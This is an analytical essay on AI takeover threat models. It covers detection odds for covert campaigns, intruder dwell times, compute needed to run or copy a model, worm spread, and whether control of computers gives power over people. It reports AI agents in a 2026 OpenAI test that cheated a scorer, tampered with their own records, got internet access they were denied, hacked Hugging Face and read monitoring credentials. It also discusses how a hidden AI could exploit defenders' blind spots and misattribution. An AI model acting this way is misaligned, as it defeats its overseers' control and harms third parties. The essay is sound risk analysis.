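A long covert campaign seems difficult because defenders could notice any of its many actions. Suppose they notice each action with probability d, independently of whether they notice the others. They miss one action with probability 1 − d, so they miss all n actions with probability (1 − d)^n. If d is 0.1%, an AI has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 actions unseen, but only a 0.005% chance, or about one in 22,000, of getting through 10,000.

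| Chance that defenders notice an action (d) | 1,000 actions, all unseen | 10,000 actions, all unseen | 100,000 actions, all unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same percentages recur because the chance of staying undetected depends almost entirely on d multiplied by n, the expected number of detections. If an AI takes ten times as many actions, its chance of being detected on each one must be ten times lower to keep the same overall chance of staying undetected.

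A superintelligence would presumably favour actions that defenders rarely notice. If it cut d, the chance of detection per action, from 0.1% to 0.001%, it would have a 90% chance of completing 10,000 actions undetected. Whether it could do so depends on the defenders as well as on the AI. The AI can't be sure what each defender is watching, and it can't find out by trial and error without risking exposure. Waiting for safer opportunities would give its maker time to replace it and rival companies time to build something equally capable.

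The assumption that detections are independent is weaker. If a security team has no tool that registers a certain kind of activity, it will miss every instance. If there is a 50% chance that the defenders have such a blind spot and notice nothing, and a 50% chance that they notice 0.2% of actions, the average chance of detection per action is still 0.1%. But the chance of getting through 10,000 actions unseen is now 50% instead of 0.005%. People who conclude that secrecy is impossible because small chances of detection add up over many actions are assuming that the defenders have no such blind spot.

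Dependence can also work against the AI. Once defenders notice one action, they search their records for others, so a single slip may expose a whole campaign. A blind spot in one organisation may not exist in the next, which has different staff and tools. The formula's assumption of independent chances is therefore closer to the truth for an AI that spreads through many organisations than for one that stays inside a single company.

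The formula also assumes that the campaign ends the first time an action is noticed. Suppose instead that only one noticed action in a hundred leads someone to identify the AI and stop it. If d is 0.1%, each action then has a 0.001% chance of ending the campaign, and the AI has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 actions. Defenders who mishandle 99 of every 100 alarms therefore help the AI as much as a hundredfold reduction in d would.

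Nobody can measure d for an AI that doesn't exist, so the formula can't give a probability of takeover. It does show what to look for in real cases: how long intruders go undetected, whether they are found one at a time or all at once, and what people do after an alarm.

### Human intruders

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service breached the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. In 2021 GAO had dated the start of the campaign to September 2019. From February 2020 the intruders hid code in Orion, which got them into the networks of several federal agencies. The US government's cybersecurity agency first alerted other federal agencies in December 2020,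 between 15 and 23 months after the breach, depending on which starting date is right.

In late May 2020, more than six months before SolarWinds learned of the attack, the Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic between a server running a trial copy of Orion and an unfamiliar outside system. The department didn't realise what it had found, according to Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), which cites an investigation by *Wired*. The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems that June. The company learned of the attack only on December 12, according to its account quoted by TechTarget.

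For more than a year, human spies maintained the kind of secrecy that a superintelligence would need in takeover scenarios. Some of their actions went unseen, and people who noticed something didn't understand it. But the spies were after documents to read, and reading them doesn't disrupt the victim's organisation. An AI that wants power has to use what it takes, for instance by spending money or acquiring hardware, and people can see this without ever looking at a network log.

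Most intruders are discovered much sooner. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on "dwell time", the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to a subset of intruders who stay longer. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using one espionage tool lasted nearly 400 days.

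The espionage figure is the better guide to an intruder that wants to stay hidden, because ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment. Even that figure is probably too low, because Mandiant can measure dwell time only for intrusions that somebody found. Victims were the first to discover the intrusion in only 52% of cases, and in the rest they heard about it from someone outside.

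About half of the espionage cases lasted longer than the median of 122 days. If an AI had footholds in ten unrelated organisations, each with an even chance of lasting longer than that, the chance that all ten would do so is one in 1,024. If it had reached all ten through one shared product, as the Russian spies did in the SolarWinds case, the chance could be close to one in two. Many victims in that case had the same blind spot, and Mandiant's discovery of the intrusion in December 2020 removed it for all of them at once.

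A dwell time of two weeks is reassuring only if two weeks is too short to do serious damage. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second gang, and Kutscher reports that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An AI able to do in a week what takes a team of spies a year would need to stay hidden for much less time than they do.

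### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident contains enough dates to reconstruct what people noticed and how they interpreted it.

| Date (2026) | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note on a shared software server, asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes, and a message board develops | No known response |
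| Around May 26 | Agents get internet access that OpenAI had tried to deny them | An internal team sees instances of this and sees an agent using the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a security test and its message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' heavy activity knocks out the server | Responders open an incident, find that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuild the server. The leaders in charge don't know of the message board. Testing resumes on July 7 |
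| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice the break-in |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It blames an AI agent system but doesn't know whose |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Responders trace it to a security test but see no link with Hugging Face |
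| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compare findings and make the link |

Detecting forbidden activity is of little use unless the news reaches somebody with the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI staff saw an agent doing something forbidden in late May, but the activity went on for another eight weeks. Some people at OpenAI knew about the message board by June 27, yet the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about it on July 5.

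According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the alerts of June 27 and July 5 came from tests in which the agents' job was to hack, so break-in attempts were expected and the alerts seemed to have an innocent explanation. This applies less to the sightings in late May, because the message board had grown out of ordinary training tasks, one of which needed a missing protein database file.

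The days after July 16 show how people can see an attack clearly and still look for the wrong culprit. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous agent system drove the whole intrusion. The company could not tell whether the attacker had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or was using an open-weight one, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. Both possibilities assume that a person had sent the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between this disclosure and OpenAI's public admission. Meanwhile, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face because it thought it might be a victim.

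The companies worked out what had happened because each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. If the agents had been running on rented machines, with no developer monitoring them, there might have been no second investigation to compare with the first.

### What the agents were hiding, and from whom

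The incident supports the claims about wrong suspects and missed warnings, but it is weak evidence for a hidden takeover because the agents were trying to pass a test. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from those 198. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) presents the findings of independent investigations by METR and Redwood Research. The agents had quickly found a way to produce answers without doing the work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting the cheating. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

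The AIs tried to conceal things, and some worked on tampering with the records of their own actions. But OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, and they wrote quite openly about their deceptions in their reasoning. They also overloaded a server, which people at OpenAI were bound to notice. An AI trying to hide from its makers would presumably have avoided that.

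People worried about takeover can fairly answer that a record altered to fool a scorer may also fool a person who reads it later. The agents also gained access that would have helped them hide. Within three hours of the alert on July 19, they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. But having this access does not show that they planned to use it against human investigators, and nobody has found such a plan in this case.

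The incident therefore offers some evidence of how people respond to an AI that is barely hiding, but little evidence of how well an AI can hide. Hugging Face, the victim, caught the intrusion within days despite having no warning, well inside Mandiant's two-week median, while OpenAI had several warnings and took eight weeks. The difference may be due to what each company expected, since Hugging Face had no innocent explanation for an intruder on its servers.

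OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It believes the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but an incident is easier to catch when its details are already known. The method also depends on models continuing to reason in writing.

### What other companies found when they looked

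After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A fourth case emerged in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and that a wider search of 481 million found no more.

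Axios reports that Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

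Of these cases, Anthropic's came closest to going unseen. The evidence sat in the company's files until an embarrassing incident at another firm gave it a reason to look. The discoveries then came close together because one model's exposure led to searches for others, which is bad for an AI that relies on nobody looking. But those searches were possible only because there were transcripts of the tests. If an AI copied itself to outside hardware, its maker would have no transcripts of what it did there, and investigators would have to work from the victims' evidence, as Hugging Face did.

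These incidents were all discovered, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed, and they don't justify assuming that the number is large. Anthropic's wider search covered more than three thousand times as many transcripts as its first and found nothing new, which is mild evidence that such break-ins are rare in its own records.

### Whether anyone would suspect an AI

Kraus called it "seriously implausible" that the humans in the Sable story fail to suspect an AI in a world with systems that capable. Events have borne out the narrow point that people would suspect one. Hugging Face named an AI agent system as its attacker within days. It had some precedent, since Anthropic had announced in November 2025 that it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) treated the July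 attack as part of a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

Investigators who suspect an AI may not suspect that it is acting on its own, though, because a person could be using it to hack. As more criminals and governments use AI agents for their attacks, finding one in a network becomes weaker evidence that it is acting on its own. Investigators would probably assume at first that somebody sent it. The Sable story could be fixed by having its intelligence agencies recognise the attacks as the work of AI and spend their time looking for the government behind it.

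Misattribution protects an AI from its maker and from governments that might hunt for it everywhere, but it does little to protect the AI's access to any particular system. In July the mistake ended four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, because the agents' maker was running its own investigation and came forward. If no maker came forward, the mistake could last much longer, but investigators would still be trying to shut the attacker out. Hugging Face closed the holes, removed the intruder and replaced credentials without knowing whose agents they were.

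Defenders also have AI. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously check what more capable systems write and do. Hugging Face already had a similar system, which used a language model to sift security signals from its own network. It found the attack by connecting several actions that might each have passed unnoticed. The formula leaves out this kind of dependence between detections, which favours the defender. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. For an attacker to have even odds of getting that many actions past a defender who judged each one separately, the chance of detection per action, d, would have to be about one in 25,000.

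Hugging Face ran into an unexpected problem with this defence. The commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. The problem would be more serious if the AI doing the checking shared the aims of the AI it was checking. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is in roughly that position, since its maker relies on it for safety research.

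Kraus's objection is strongest against the plague in the Sable story, because years of worldwide harm would give many investigators, with different tools and blind spots, time to consider every explanation. It is much weaker against a story that needs only two months of confusion inside one company, because agents that were hardly trying to deceive OpenAI's staff confused them for about that long.

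## What control of "all systems" would require

An AI that hides inside one company for two months controls, at most, that company's computers. Takeover stories tend to go further, with an AI gaining control of "all systems". That phrase can mean four things, some far harder to achieve than others.

Taken literally, "all systems" covers every connected device, including doorbells and fridges. There are billions of these devices, they run thousands of different programs, and many are off at any given time. The takeover argument doesn't depend on controlling all of them, because an AI that controlled the banks and power stations would gain little from also controlling the remaining household devices.

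Getting enough hardware to keep running after its maker tries to switch it off is a much smaller goal for an AI than controlling all systems. Sable does this by renting computers with stolen money. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* doesn't need to rent any, because its maker votes to leave it on.

The AI companies' data centres also matter because whoever runs them can build a rival AI. An AI that wants no competitor has to control those data centres, sabotage the research there, or reach an agreement with whatever AI they produce.

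That leaves the systems behind power, money, communications and weapons. Bengio and colleagues name energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms as critical environments. They say the danger also depends on what an AI can reach and what its operators permit it to do. For example, an AI that a bank has authorized to handle its payments doesn't need to break into the payment system.

Controlling "enough computers" would therefore mean having hardware the AI can keep running on, some way to deal with rival developers, and control over some critical systems, possibly through the people who run them.

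### The hardware for one large model

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an idea of the hardware involved. It has 2.4 trillion weights and uses only about 95 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). But the selection changes from one token to the next, so all 2.4 trillion must be kept in memory that the chips can reach quickly. The chipmaker NVIDIA says running the model takes "data-center-scale" computing power.

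The hardware needed to run one copy of a model depends on how precisely the computer stores each weight. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file but usually lowers quality somewhat. The setup guide *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, from the free software project vLLM, lists how many Nvidia B300 chips one copy needs at each precision.

For an example of a cluster that an AI might steal, take the 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips on which the French company Mistral trained a model over about two months, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each of those chips has as much memory as a B300, the cluster could hold between 166 and 500 copies of Qwen3.8. (A tebibyte, or TiB, is about 1.1 trillion bytes.)

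| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Chips for one copy | Copies on 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.45 TiB | 24 | 166 |
| 8 | 2.27 TiB | 16 | 250 |
| 4 | 1.32 TiB | 8 | 500 |

One copy can do many jobs at once. In a test that vLLM reports, a 4-bit copy on eight chips handled 128 short requests at once and produced about 18 tokens per second for each, several times faster than people talk. At that rate, 500 copies could run 64,000 agents on short tasks. Agents on long tasks need more memory to track what they have done. At the model's standard maximum length, roughly 200,000 words, a copy had room for only 25 requests, so the whole cluster could run 12,500 agents. For comparison, the fictional OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4.

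Mistral would soon notice if all 4,000 chips stopped working on its model. But a single 4-bit copy of the AI would take up only 0.2% of them, and Mistral's staff might mistake the loss of those chips for a fault or a colleague's experiment.

These figures describe a current model, which is not a superintelligence. A more capable AI might need far more hardware, or its designers might find ways to run it on less.

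### Why laptops and phones are a poor home

The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 needs about 1,740 gigabytes of memory, including space for its computations. It would fill the memory of more than a hundred 16-gigabyte laptops, even if they were running nothing else.

The laptops would also have to pass results to one another constantly. NVIDIA's 72-chip rack moves 130 terabytes per second between its chips, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is more than 100,000 times slower than that per-chip rate. If 109 laptops each held a slice of the model and each took 20 milliseconds to pass its result to the next, a single token would take more than two seconds. Eight data-centre chips produce over a hundred tokens per second. The laptops could work on many texts in parallel, so their total output would fall less than their speed on each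 text, but the chain would still stall whenever someone closed one of them.

Communication is a bottleneck even inside a data centre. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of running Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. On average, communication between chips took up 89.4% of the running time. The model can run on two ordinary AI servers, but the cloud company Hyperstack reports that its maker recommends at least 64 closely linked chips, because larger groups with fast links run it more efficiently.

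Electricity is a further obstacle. A server with eight chips of this kind draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, about as much as a dozen American homes use on average. Five hundred of these servers would need about 7 megawatts, which is hard to hide anywhere except in a data centre.

An AI could still control ordinary devices remotely and leave small models on them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a small model that runs on farmers' phones in East Africa without any signal, but that model is built to diagnose cassava leaves. Millions of hacked phones would extend an AI's reach, but they couldn't run the AI itself if its data-centre copies stopped running.

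### Copying without permission

Many companies and some individuals can afford a few dozen chips. An AI acting alone would have to obtain the chips, move its weights onto them and keep them running.

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to a large population of AI agents that copy themselves without permission, earn money through fraud and spend it on scattered, hidden clusters of chips. The analysis covered the external obstacles that capable agents would face. The models of 2024 could not have carried out such a plan.

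Bengio and colleagues judged in a February 2026 report that AI could not yet operate autonomously for long enough. Agents lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on other steps towards replication were uneven. Both models were already old when the report came out.

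The report's judgement about autonomy quickly became outdated. It said agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By September, Mozilla was listing the model Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding half the time on tasks of about twelve hours. That is a looser standard than reliability, but the tasks are much longer.

Newer evidence on self-copying comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), which reports that models can do both and includes a chain of copies across geographically dispersed machines. The paper distinguishes between people who deliberately release a self-replicating agent and an AI that replicates on its own initiative. A demonstration of ability bears more directly on deliberate release, since an AI acting alone would also need a reason to replicate.

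An AI might not have to leave its maker's data centre, because the weights and chips are already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), the main finding was that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without authorisation. As a way for an AI to get the hardware it needs to keep running, this is a more immediate concern than escape, though the company can still switch off its own machines once it finds out.

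In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", a lower grade than they gave to loss of control overall. Their grade doesn't count against the May demonstration, which involved newer systems than they reviewed. They also point out that the best evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly. Collecting it would mean releasing a model onto the open internet to find out whether it can survive there.

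If an AI's maker keeps its weights secret, the size of the file is an obstacle to copying them elsewhere. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, noted that the weights of leading models run to terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Sending the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 would take about 32 hours at 100 megabits per second, but only about 20 minutes over a data-centre line a hundred times faster. File size therefore helps prevent theft mainly when somebody monitors or limits outgoing traffic.

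A covert campaign fails if defenders notice one action and trace it, but once an AI has several copies running in different places, defenders have to find every copy to remove it. Suppose the AI has 20 copies with unrelated hosts, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one survives is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, it is still 18%. These figures assume that finding one copy doesn't help to find the rest, which is doubtful if the AI paid for them all from the same account. A single surviving copy on eight chips would also be far from taking over all systems.

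### How far worms and bad updates have spread

Controlling a great many machines is a different problem from surviving on a few. The largest outbreaks of worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, give some idea of what is possible, as does one accident.

| Event | Date | Machines affected | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red worm | July 2001 | Over 359,000 in a day | Microsoft's web server software |
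| Slammer worm | January 2003 | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | Microsoft's database software |
| Witty worm | March 2004 | About 12,000, in under an hour | One company's security software |
| Conficker worm | From November 2008 | Several million | Windows |
| Mirai malware | 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Cameras, routers and similar devices with factory-set passwords |
| Faulty CrowdStrike update | July 2024 | 8.5 million | CrowdStrike's security software on Windows |

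Slammer, the fastest worm of its time, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), which calculated the rate from the worm's traffic. Slammer had no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, so airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. Many sites were blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could.

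An AI could not spread its weights this way, because Slammer was 376 bytes long and the smallest version of Qwen3.8 in the table above is almost four billion times larger. But an AI could send out a program as small as Slammer and stay where it was. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped its noisy search for new victims and lain dormant on 75,000 machines, leaving many of them impossible to identify.

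The largest number in the table comes from a faulty CrowdStrike update. Customers had chosen to install CrowdStrike's software and let it update itself, so the update did not have to break in. It reached less than 1% of Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of those belonged to organisations that run critical services. The share of the world's computers that an AI controls is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do. However, the update only made computers crash, while an AI that wanted to use those machines would have needed to keep them working.

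Each of these outbreaks reached only machines that shared the software it targeted. Slammer could not infect a computer without Microsoft's database software, however well connected the computer was. Running rare software offers less protection than one might expect, though. Moore and colleagues predicted that a fast worm could infect even a population of 20,000 machines within an hour. The next year, the Witty worm infected a population of 12,000 within that time, and CAIDA, a research centre that measures internet traffic, found that it too spread far too fast for people to intervene.

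AI may weaken the protection that variety provides. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that a worm with AI could look for flaws in systems its makers knew nothing about, whereas Slammer depended on one flaw its author had chosen in advance. The AI would still have to find a new way into each product, and each attempt would add to the risk of detection.

Isolated and manual systems are harder to reach. Someone has to carry a program to a computer with no network connection, and a valve that opens only by hand needs a worker willing to turn it. During the CrowdStrike outage, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, which was slow but kept passengers moving. Organisations can weaken these protections without being attacked. A utility gives up some of its isolation when it connects its controls to the internet for convenience or lets an AI agent operate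 them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An AI that finds flaws in software can also help repair them. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and patch many flaws in their own software. The security specialist Bruce Schneier describes this in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, published on Schneier on Security. Mistral likewise planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights of its new model.

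Defenders have two advantages: they can examine their own code before they release it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. If AI finds most of a product's flaws before release, an attacker with the same AI will find few left.

An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and writing a patch is quicker than getting everyone to install it. In July 2002, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited six months later. At least 75,000 machines still lacked the patch when the worm appeared.

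Estimates of the defenders' head start are not much longer than that. Mozilla finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Schneier assumes that other leading models are a few months behind Anthropic's and that open ones are less than a year behind. By Mozilla's estimate, anyone with enough hardware can run a comparable model, without a company monitoring its use, in less time than the owners of those 75,000 machines had to install one repair. AI could also speed up the installation of repairs, but a hospital still has to test an update before relying on it to run its equipment.

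Schneier gives two reasons why the head start may be even shorter. A British group found that an already publicly available OpenAI model was as powerful as Mythos. A company in Prague reproduced the few Mythos abilities that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model and a better "harness", the ordinary code that directs a model and gives it tools. Schneier concludes that banning a model provides only a short delay, which is useful only if people use it to prepare. More than a hundred companies, including Anthropic and Google, took a similar view in an open letter in August 2026. They warned of a "limited window" to prepare for far more widespread and sophisticated attacks (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*).

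In June, a reader of Schneier's essay asked why there had been no huge increase in successful attacks if AI is so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The Hugging Face break-in came later, but one break-in is not a huge increase. Criminals may be slow to adopt new tools, or a lack of exploitable flaws may never have been what held them back. A thief who gets into a bank's network still has to get money out and keep it. If such difficulties limit human criminals, they would also limit an AI that had broken into many systems but had not yet gained anything by it.

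Most of this debate assumes that law-abiding companies have the best models. In a takeover, the misaligned AI might be the newest model at the leading company. Defenders would then have older or weaker models, and the attacker would have a head start of months. The defenders would still have far more chips, lawful access to the machines and the ability to unplug them. Nobody knows how much more capable the attacker would have to be to overcome those advantages.

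If the leading company used its newest model to search for flaws, it would have to trust the model to report every flaw it found. Another developer's model could check the same code, if it was good enough to find any flaws the first one left out.

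## From control of computers to power over people

Premise 5 of the takeover argument is that control of enough computers gives an AI power over people, and premise 6 is that nobody can take that power back. But an AI that controlled computers might be able to do enormous damage without being able to govern people. For example, if it controlled a power company's computers, it could black out a city, but it would find it harder to make the residents build it a data centre, because they could refuse.

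### Intelligence and power

Power over people is the ability to get an outcome even when they resist. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning. A chess champion in a locked cell may be far more intelligent than the guard but has less power. To turn intelligence into power, the champion needs something to act through, such as a tool, a bribe or a friend outside. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited, since even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would have to obey the laws of physics.

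In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" more broadly, to include money and energy technology, because they help with many different goals. An AI could gain this kind of power without taking it from anyone. If it designed and sold a cheaper battery, both it and its customers might be better off. Bales therefore asks separately whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it. A takeover would require people to lose the ability to refuse.

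Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who distrust probability figures for AI catastrophe, also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses these two concepts in place of intelligence, which it calls "slippery" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, an AI might be capable of running a hospital better than its managers do, but it has no power over the hospital until somebody puts it in charge or it takes charge by force. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

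In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make any such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design doesn't remove an external bottleneck. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does start improving itself in a loop.

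They are right that designing a better chip doesn't produce the chip. But the external limits they describe are partly recommendations. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. If the hospital's owners let the AI make every decision, they remove a limit even though the AI hasn't improved. Agent-5 gains most of its power this way.

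### Winning by a lead or by numbers

Bostrom argues that an AI could overcome resistance if it had a large enough lead to dominate the whole world, which he calls a "decisive strategic advantage". It might get one by inventing weapons that nobody could defend against, or by hacking its opponents' weapons so that they stopped working.

A large technological lead doesn't always bring dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons not to use them for conquest. An AI might lack those reasons, but it would still need factories and time to turn a design into an arsenal.

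Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. The argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves.

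Karnofsky compares hostile AI systems to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. The attackers' lack of bodies on Earth would reassure few people.

The cluster of 4,000 chips discussed earlier could run between 12,500 and 64,000 agents on a large model of 2026, so a population of 300 million agents would need between 19 million and 96 million such chips. Even 19 million chips would draw about 33 gigawatts, the output of some thirty large nuclear reactors. Better chips and smaller models would reduce the total, but nobody could overlook a population of this size.

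Karnofsky expects people to build and power the AIs for profit, so the AIs would need to hide only their aims. They would behave well until they had a chance to win together. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a takeover as plausible but questions whether it requires so many copies.

Karnofsky's argument depends more on the AIs acting together than on how many there are. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later posts. Given that assumption, it is easy to agree that people would be in trouble. The argument shows that superintelligence may not be necessary for premise 5, but it doesn't show that a large population of AIs would have a common aim.

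### Who would keep the power on

A data centre needs constant electricity, spare parts every few days or weeks, and new chips every few years. People run the power stations, make the parts and operate the chip plants, which depend on suppliers in many countries. An AI that killed or alienated these people too early would stop running. Until robots could do all of this work, it would have to keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

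The easiest way for an AI to get people to work for it is to pay them, because power station workers already work for wages and rarely know who uses the electricity. Karnofsky suggests that an AI's human allies could buy property and rent servers in their own names, so that its headquarters officially belonged to people. But wages are worth something only while banks and shops work, so an AI that relied on paid labour would have a reason to keep the economy running and avoid most of the destruction that people associate with a takeover.

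AIs could use deception to get what wages didn't cover. In one of Karnofsky's examples, AIs find holes in a company's security and use its servers as their headquarters, while making it look as if they are all working hard on its business. The company would have to keep believing this while paying for computing power that brought in no revenue. It might mistake a small diversion for waste, but a large one would show up in its accounts.

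Threats have a different drawback, since they work only on people who know about them. An AI could secretly blackmail one executive, who might still go to the police. To coerce a whole country, it would have to reveal itself. In one scenario RAND considered, AI controls water and power supplies, robots and drones. It could threaten to cut off a city that disobeyed, but the city's engineers could threaten to do the same to the AI.

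Each side could then hurt the other, but would also harm itself. People could shut down the data centres, but they might also lose payments, telephones and hospital records. Karnofsky thinks an AI headquarters could become destructive enough, and have enough human allies, that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. In such a stalemate, the AI would not yet have taken over.

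Robots could end the stalemate. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that a software update might one day turn millions of robots into bodies for hostile AI. However, a robot that carries parcels can't repair a turbine, and the robots need parts and repairs too. Even if robots could do 99% of the jobs involved in making chips and electricity, the AI would still depend on people for the other 1%. Both Sable and the AIs in *AI 2027* accordingly wait to kill people until machines can replace them, and in *AI 2027* people build most of those machines willingly. The repair industry would be a better guide to how close the world is to this point than tests of an AI's intelligence.

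### Whether planning and persuasion keep improving

An AI that depends on people for years needs a long-term plan. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that extra intelligence adds little to such plans. They compare long-term planning to weather forecasting, in which a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather, but over longer periods small uncertainties grow until neither does better than the seasonal average. Companies and countries are also loosely chaotic, because their futures depend on many people whose actions are hard to predict.

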